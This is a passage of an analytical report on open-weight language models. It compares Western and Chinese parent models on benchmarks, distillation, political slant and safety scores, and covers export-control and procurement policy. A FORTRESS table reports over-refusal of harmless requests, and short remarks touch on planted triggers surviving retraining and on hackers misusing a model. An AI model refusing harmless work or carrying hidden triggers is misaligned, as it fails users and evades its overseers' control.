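The gaps between the five models vary with the kind of work. The two American models are the best at following instructions, and all five are within 4 points of each other on multilingual knowledge, but GLM-5.2 is 19 points ahead of Inkling on command-line tasks. The table comes from Inkling's maker and covers the models as of July.

Votes from users point the same way. On Arena, a model with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

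$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

In late November 2026, the highest-rated closed model had 1527 points for general conversation and Kimi K3 had 1488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). That gap gives Kimi K3 about a 44% chance of winning a vote between the two, where 50% would mean no preference. The newer and more capable K3.1 Pro is rated slightly lower than Kimi K3, at 1483. Months of progress on difficult tasks seems to make little difference to how people rate a conversation, so an assistant that explains a church's teaching or a patient group's advice probably doesn't need the strongest parent. Voters may miss factual errors, though, so their ratings don't guarantee that the advice is right.

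An agent is different because its mistakes accumulate. If it gets each step right with probability $p$ and can't repair an error, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For a task of 50 steps,

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 \qquad\qquad 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

A difference of one percentage point per step thus removes about 40% of the successes. Real agents do notice and correct some of their errors, which makes the effect smaller, but test results show a similar pattern. Amazon's page includes results for DeepSWE, a programming test, and for Terminal-Bench Science, on which even the best closed models still fail about a third of the time:

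| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 56.6 | 1.0 |

Ergo scores less than 4 points below Kimi on DeepSWE. On the scientific tasks, it solves about two fifths fewer problems than Kimi, and Mistral's and Meta's models solve almost none. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 does little better than Mistral's and Meta's, so a parent model isn't stronger on these tasks just because it is Chinese. Amazon ran most of these tests itself. It also reports that Ergo beats Kimi by 65.4 to 58.6 on private tasks from its own businesses, but outsiders can't check that result.

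Kimi's advantage may come more from later training than from pretraining. Amazon tested how well the pretrained Ergo and Kimi models predict unseen code. Ergo scored 0.1559 nats per byte and Kimi 0.1564 (lower is better), practically a tie. Amazon ran the test itself, and it covers only code. If the result holds more widely, Western makers could close much of the gap without a new pretraining run.

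These results are weak evidence about the small models that most customizers use. At 8 billion parameters, the alternative to a Western parent is a small Qwen model, and even Lambert, a competitor, calls the small Qwen models "fantastic". Mistral claims, according to The Decoder, that its instruction-tuned Ministrals match similar open models while generating far fewer tokens. A developer can choose between the two by fine-tuning a Ministral and a Qwen of this size on the same examples and comparing their answers to questions from real users.

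### Chinese models as teachers of Western ones

An American parent model may itself have been trained on data from a Chinese model. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives Inkling as its example. Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling independently, but began its supervised fine-tuning with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reports that the company used Kimi data in the last phase of training. Raschka's technical notes on Inkling, which draw on the company's release, add that Kimi was one of several open-weight teacher models and that most of the post-training compute went into the reinforcement learning that followed.

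The company's formal documentation is less helpful. The model card mentions "synthetically generated" data but doesn't name a teacher. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in the separate training data document. A developer who chose Inkling to avoid Chinese influence and read only its model card would not learn about Kimi.

Inkling isn't the only non-Chinese model trained on data from Chinese models. NVIDIA lists such data among the post-training material for a Nemotron model. Sequoia's explanation is partly that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid other companies to train competing models on their systems' answers, while Moonshot's open weights gave Thinking Machines a teacher model it could lawfully use. Meta has since offered an American alternative, Muse Spark Open, whose licence allows developers to distil smaller models from it. But Muse Spark Open is well behind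 Kimi K3.1 Pro on the tests above, so a laboratory that wants the strongest lawful teacher still has a reason to pick Kimi.

Whether Inkling picked up Kimi's political slant depends mainly on what Thinking Machines used Kimi to write. Code and mathematics would have passed on little of it, as with DeepSeek's distilled models. Answers to general questions would have been riskier, since Kimi K2.5 failed most of Ko's questions on Taiwan and 30 stock answers were enough to change a small Qwen model.

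The large share of computing that went into reinforcement learning is little reassurance. Lambert argues that teachers matter less now that models learn mostly from practice, which is plausible for skills such as programming. But rewards for working code don't train a model to describe Taiwan differently. If Inkling picked up any stock answers early in post-training, they could have survived the rest of it, unless some of the later training dealt with politics.

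The hidden transfer seen in the number-list experiments is less likely here because Inkling and Kimi don't share starting weights. The check is the same as for a Chinese parent.

### The preferences of Western makers

A parent model with no Chinese influence would still not be neutral. In Bladon and Bent's test, a Mistral model leaned against China. This is a reason to test Mistral Large 4, but the result may not apply to it, because the tested model was older and much smaller.

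Makers also decide how cautious a model should be. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others can modify and run open weights on their own, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026). Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested it for flattery, encouraging emotional dependence and agreeing with users' delusions.

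Few people would object to these aims, but they still involve judgements on which communities differ. Inkling's model card includes FORTRESS, a safety test with one score for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. Higher is better on both:

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (US, closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| Inkling (US) | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (US) | 77.6% | 90.5% |
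| GLM-5.2 (China) | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 36.0% | 98.5% |

The American open models are more cautious about harmful requests than the Chinese ones, although GLM-5.2 is close to Nemotron on both measures. A school might prefer Inkling's balance to DeepSeek's. A charity that advises drug users on avoiding overdoses needs frank answers to questions that many models treat as dangerous, so it might have to retrain an American parent more than a Chinese one.

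The charity could instead start from a Ministral or Olmo checkpoint and write its own examples of when to answer and when to refuse. Using Ai2's public instruction data for Olmo would save time, but the charity's model would also pick up some of Ai2's choices, including the left-leaning tilt that Ceron and colleagues measured.

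## What diversity of values would remain if Western developers stopped releasing strong weights?

Suppose no Western developer published strong weights after December 2026. The weights already on Hugging Face would stay available but become outdated, and all new frontier-class weights would come from China. A school or a charity could still build on an existing Ministral or Gemma checkpoint, but a company that needed the newest abilities would have to start from a Chinese model.

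By a simple count, there would be about a third fewer parent models to choose from. The range of values would probably shrink less, as long as Chinese labs kept publishing pretrained checkpoints in sizes that small groups can afford to retrain.

### How close the scenario is

In the summer of 2026 the market was already close to this scenario. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* by Transpacifica, written when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was among the strongest open models, describes Chinese laboratories as the source of "practically all of the up-to-date open LLMs in the world today". Meta, whose Llama models had helped popularize open weights, had launched its flagship Muse Spark in April without releasing the weights. OpenAI and Google still offered open model families, but they provided their most capable systems only through services they control, as Krywko notes in *China's open AI strategy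 is changing the race* (2026).

Later releases suggest that Western developers are not stopping. Thinking Machines, Meta, Mistral and Amazon published large models between July and December. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in early October. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), NVIDIA has invested about $800 million in Reflection and was considering a larger stake or hiring its core team. In March, NVIDIA also set up the Nemotron Coalition, in which Mistral, Perplexity, Thinking Machines and India's Sarvam pool research, data and computing to build open models, as Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

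NVIDIA's interest in open models is likely to last, because the company sells more chips when more people run them. Meta's is harder to predict, since the company closed its flagship in April and published an open version in October. Rai describes the summer's open releases from Meta and NVIDIA as a response to Qwen's success. If that is right, weaker Chinese competition might lead Western companies to publish fewer open models.

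Western weights would soon stop being frontier-class. If Ergo had no successor, its lag of 177 days in early December 2026 would grow by a day every day. If "frontier-class" means within a year of the best closed models, Ergo would no longer qualify by the end of June 2027.

Small models stay in use much longer, as Meta's have. But their knowledge gets out of date, so a civics tutor built in 2029 on a 2026 checkpoint would need current documents in its prompt to discuss the latest elections.

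### An effective number of parents

Counting makers is misleading when one of them has most of the users. Economists and ecologists often use an effective number instead:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of new derivatives built on maker $i$'s models. The result is 5 when five makers have equal shares and close to 1 when one maker has almost all the derivatives.

In February 2026 Qwen had 69% and Meta 11%. Lambert and Brand put Google at about 10% over the previous year, which is the closest available figure for that month. If the remaining 10% belongs to many makers too small to affect the sum, then

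$$N = \frac{1}{0.69^2 + 0.11^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 2.0$$

Without Meta and Google, and with their users spread over the other makers in proportion to existing shares, Qwen's share rises to 0.69/0.79, or 87%. The effective number falls to

$$N = \frac{1}{0.873^2} \approx 1.3$$

Other reasonable assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumption | With Meta and Google | Without them |
|---|---|---|
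| February shares, users spread in proportion | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| February shares, all users switch to Qwen | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| February shares, all users switch to one other Chinese laboratory | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Typical shares for the year to March 2026, users spread in proportion | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The last row assigns 40% to Qwen, the lower end of Lambert and Brand's estimate for that year, and 10% each to Meta and Google. The equal split of the rest among four other makers is a guess. The level of diversity depends heavily on the period, and the February shares make the field look unusually concentrated. The relative loss is more stable, at about 35% with the February shares and 30% with the yearly ones.

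In the third row, the loss almost disappears because all of Meta's and Google's users switch to a second Chinese laboratory. That laboratory would need a range of small models like Alibaba's, and no other Chinese laboratory's range has been as popular so far.

The figure of 1.3 understates the loss because the remaining 10% includes Mistral, NVIDIA and other Western makers, who would also stop publishing in this scenario. Also removing just the European models, which had 4% in February, lowers the figure to about 1.2. The drop would be gradual, though, because developers could keep using old Llama and Gemma weights for years. The calculation also treats Alibaba as a single parent, although it publishes many separate sets of weights.

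### From parents to values

Models with different names and owners can be built on the same base model. Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and had some government funding, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Abeja's model, also Japanese and government-funded, is built on Qwen, as is Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* uses these examples to show how far Chinese weights have spread, but they don't show whether the finished models have Chinese, Japanese or Singaporean values. Models that share a base can also behave in opposite ways, as R1 and R1 1776 do on the prompts that R1 censors.

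Ecologists have a version of the effective number that allows for similarity between species, and it can separate the two kinds of diversity here. Let $w$ be the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the values of two derivatives of the same parent, and $b$ the average similarity between derivatives of different parents. With $H = \sum_i s_i^2$, the effective number of value sets is

$$D = \frac{1}{wH + b(1-H)}$$

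If $w = b$, derivatives of one parent differ as much as derivatives of different parents, and losing parents costs nothing. If $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, the formula reduces to the simple count. Two invented cases show how much depends on the difference between $w$ and $b$:

| Similarity within one parent ($w$) | Similarity between parents ($b$) | $D$ with Meta and Google | $D$ without them |
|---|---|---|---|
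| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Both cases start with the same diversity, but the first loses a quarter of it and the second about 5%.

### How similar derivatives of one parent are

To measure $w$ and $b$, researchers would have to collect many derivatives of Qwen, Llama and Gemma and ask each one the same questions about religion, family and politics. None of the studies described so far did this, so the evidence is indirect.

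Bladon and Bent's scores suggest that developers create much of the difference between models after pretraining. On the scale of preference for China, the seven checkpoints range from −1.47 to −0.15, a spread of 1.3, while the chat models range from −2.77 to +2.91, a spread of 5.7. Without the three Western families, the Chinese checkpoints would still cover the full 1.3 points, but only because of GLM's anomalous checkpoint. The Chinese chat models would cover 3.6 of the 5.7 points, and the part of the range that clearly favours other countries over China would be missing.

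On this one measure, developers limited to Chinese checkpoints would lose very little, but those limited to Chinese chat models would lose one side of the range.

DeepSeek's distilled models also suggest that the base model matters less than what developers do with it, since the versions built on Qwen and Llama both censored little, and to almost the same degree.

Other results suggest that derivatives of one parent model keep more in common. Ko's edited Qwen model largely kept its position on Taiwan. Subliminal learning could also make derivatives with the same starting weights more alike if developers trained them on each other's outputs.

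Peng and colleagues found shared political leanings, which suggests that models built on different base models may already be fairly similar. Developers train on much of the same web text and often on the output of each other's models, so losing Western base models may remove less variety than one would expect from the names of the developers. The loss could still remove something important to a particular community.

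### What developers could do with Chinese weights alone

A developer could still choose among Chinese makers, whose models differ considerably even on Chinese politics. A church or a patients' association could also keep retraining small public checkpoints, as long as Alibaba keeps publishing them.

The largest models are harder to retrain. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Krywko, so its weights fill 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision, almost three times as much as Inkling's. The low computing cost of R1's post-training is a poor guide to the cost of retraining a model this large, because R1 is only a quarter the size of Kimi K3 and the figure leaves out the staff and experience needed to do the work. Perplexity and Microsoft, which both retrained R1, had plenty of staff and experience.

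Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Even if it released the weights, few developers outside large companies could change the models' values by training. Most would rely on a system prompt.

The remaining diversity would probably depend on model size. Small derivatives could have almost as wide a range of values as today, while derivatives of the most capable models would mostly keep the values of a few Chinese companies. The difference would be greater if makers published their largest models only as finished chat models, as Amazon and Thinking Machines already do.

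### Whether Chinese laboratories will keep publishing

Chinese companies publish weights for commercial reasons that could change. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that open weights let a company with few chips reach users through other people's hardware. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once other companies host the model, they can serve the customers Moonshot can't, while Moonshot keeps selling subscriptions and access through its own service. A company with enough chips to serve everyone would have less reason to publish its weights.

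Alibaba has already become more selective about releasing weights. In the spring of 2026, it kept its best model closed for the first time. DeepSeek and Moonshot published strong models soon afterwards, so Transpacifica attributed the decision to company strategy rather than government pressure. In November, Alibaba again withheld the weights when it unveiled its newest flagship, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. ByteDance also keeps its top products closed.

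Closed flagships may matter less to customizers than they seem to, because most derivatives come from small Qwen models, which these decisions don't cover. A restrictive licence could affect a business much as closure would, even if the weights stay public. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are an early example.

### China's proposed export controls

The Chinese government could also limit releases. In mid-2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed.

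The ministry then published a formal proposal on 16 October. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft adds 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, and companies would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any of these tests:

- it took at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
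- it ranks among the world's top ten on public measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The Straits Times describes a narrower scope, in which the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data". This is a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked.

No Chinese model had passed the computing threshold by 20 October. The largest training runs had used about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of that threshold. Only four Chinese models had passed the size threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. A small Qwen model is far below both thresholds, but it might still count as one of the world's most used. The ranking test is vague enough that ChinaTalk expects it could cover some weaker models.

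China's draft export controls have large exceptions for open models. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson says that the controls don't cover technology already in the public domain, and that exports for open-source development would get automatic licences on registration. Developers could therefore keep the Chinese weights they have. Shivam quotes Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who says it is unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

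The draft's most worrying detail for value customization is that it also lists "key checkpoints", along with source code and training methods. If regulators approved finished chat models quickly but held back checkpoints, developers would get the maker's capabilities and its political training together. The draft doesn't restrict access through websites and programming interfaces, so ordinary users would notice little of the restrictions on people who need the weights.

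The licensing rules were still a draft in November, but the same announcement has required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. Whether free publication counts as an export is uncertain, although ChinaTalk points out that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so at least one major release has gone ahead under the new regime. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing is showing it could shut off the supply but is not doing so now.

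Other signals from China are mixed. Homeland Security News Wire contrasts Xi Jinping's unconditional support for open source with the planning ministry's demand for compliance systems and with work on standards for releasing and reusing open models. Tencent and Moonshot also reduced the cyberattack abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, respectively, before releasing them. These changes affect hacking, not opinions, but developers could make political changes at the same stage.

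### American restrictions

The United States had no general ban on Chinese open models in early December 2026. Several narrower measures were in force, and others were proposals or only reports of discussions:

| Measure | Status | Effect on people who build on Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | In force | Keeps DeepSeek out of the systems of federal civilian agencies |
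| Z.ai's place on the Entity List, a trade blacklist | In force since January 2025 | Restricts American exports to Z.ai |
| Rule on remote access to advanced chips | In force since 16 November 2026 | None directly, but it may slow the training of new Chinese models |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposed | Would bar the Defense Department from using models by listed Chinese makers, and their derivatives |
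| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced on 1 October and sent to committee | Would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them |
| Ban in high-risk critical infrastructure | Recommended by two House committee chairmen | Would add some private operators |
| More blacklisting, and official warnings to companies | Reported as under discussion | Unclear |

The proposals could affect many customized models. Zhou describes section 1651 as covering models whose weights or training outputs derive substantially from a listed system through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Even Inkling, which was trained on Kimi-generated data, might then count as a Chinese derivative, depending on what "substantially" means.

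A rule based on ancestry can't separate good derivatives from bad ones, because it would exclude a Qwen checkpoint that a developer had carefully retrained on its own values but allow a Llama model trained on slanted data. Ancestry is more relevant to a planted trigger, because retraining may not remove the trigger. The right rule therefore depends on whether the government fears open censorship or hidden behaviour.

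By mid-October, the House had passed one version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still trying to add stricter chip controls to the bill on 1 December. Congress has not yet passed the FIREWALL Act, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If it doesn't do so before the session ends in early January, the Act's sponsors will have to introduce it again.

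The committee chairmen's proposals are part of the November joint House report on Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* names Anysphere among the companies the committees examined. Anysphere built the main model for its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot base model. Under the FIREWALL Act, it might be unable to sell such a product to the federal government. The federal purchasing rule would not affect a publisher that sells a tutor to local schools, but the publisher might still avoid Chinese base models so that it could sell to government customers in the future.

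Further blacklisting is much less certain. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. The article claims that listing them would block American access to their technology without a licence. Z.ai's case makes that doubtful, because the company has been on the list for almost two years, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), yet sells its models through Amazon's cloud service.

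American policy may reduce the supply of Chinese models more effectively by limiting the computing power available for training. The November chip rule requires foreign data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify their end users, and it requires licences for chip sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce Department says it aims to stop companies from getting around existing controls by renting chips abroad, as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

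Anthropic has made its models harder to copy through distillation. Zhou reports the company's claim that new safeguards cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. If that is accurate, Chinese laboratories that relied on such text may progress more slowly. Their models may also become less like Claude, which would slightly increase the diversity of parent models.

All these measures could backfire, because leaving Chinese laboratories with less computing power would give them more reason to let others host their models. The measures would have little effect on the small models that most customizers use, which need far fewer chips to train.

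### The case for more Western releases

Lambert started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025, after a series of strong Chinese releases, to argue for more American investment in open models. In support, he and Brand report that NVIDIA, Ai2, IBM and other newer American makers had about 56 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026, compared with 942 million for Qwen. Qwen's total covers a longer period, which exaggerates the gap, but the gap would still be very large over equal periods.

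More American releases would directly raise the effective number of parent models, but they would add less to the range of values if the new models all came from a few similar companies and were trained on the same data. Ai2, where Lambert works, publishes OLMo's checkpoints and training data, which are more useful for customization than another chat model would be.

In a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong argues that companies that adopt open Chinese models improve and adapt them, which attracts more users and helps China set technical standards. Luong adds that using the models in factories then produces data for training better ones, and that chip controls leave much of this process unaffected because small specialized models need less computing.

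The paper also shows that dependence on Chinese models doesn't come from a lack of American releases. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI's database listed 622 open American models and 337 Chinese ones, but developers preferred the Chinese ones. Publishing more American models therefore won't restore diversity unless people want to build on them. The paper focuses on economic power and covers censorship only briefly.

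Businesses also have reason to want open weights from several countries. In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to American citizens, and the model was unavailable worldwide for three weeks. Hindustan Times reports that this led many companies to try open alternatives, many of them Chinese. A developer who has downloaded a model's weights can't lose access this way, whichever government imposes the restriction.

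### The case for Western restraint

Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape," but doesn't give Ball's reasoning. One possible argument is that any cloud company can sell access to published weights, which makes it hard for the maker to earn back the cost of training. In an example from Hindustan Times, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for a model that another provider offered for $0.18.

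If makers of open models can't cover their costs, only states and companies with other income will be able to train large ones, leaving fewer parent models. That possibility is a serious objection to treating openness as a guarantee of diversity. It is less convincing as a prediction, because Chan points out that companies like Moonshot still earn money from their own services, and Ball works for a company that sells access to closed models.

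The safety argument is stronger. A maker can't withdraw published weights or stop people from removing their safeguards. Ding and Anderson report that, according to CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organizations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models to become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. Anthropic has kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release for such reasons.

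Critics can fairly object that, for abilities that are already public, Western restraint achieves little if Chinese laboratories publish models of similar strength. But the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the closed frontier, so restraint can give defenders some time to prepare for abilities that only the best closed models have. It can't prevent those abilities from spreading as long as others publish.

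New safety laws could also make this scenario more likely. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers of covered models to let the National Security Agency examine them before release. According to MeriTalk, release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations. The agency might well ask for more before an open release than before a hosted one, because developers can't fix weights after publishing them.

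Safety and diversity of values conflict mainly over the largest models. An 8-billion-parameter Ministral gives an attacker little that a Qwen model of the same size doesn't, so a Western company could keep its strongest model closed and still publish small ones every year. Schools, churches and patients' associations would then have a choice of up-to-date base models at sizes they can afford to retrain. Developers of long-running agents would benefit much less, because they need the strongest open-weight models, most of which would still be Chinese.
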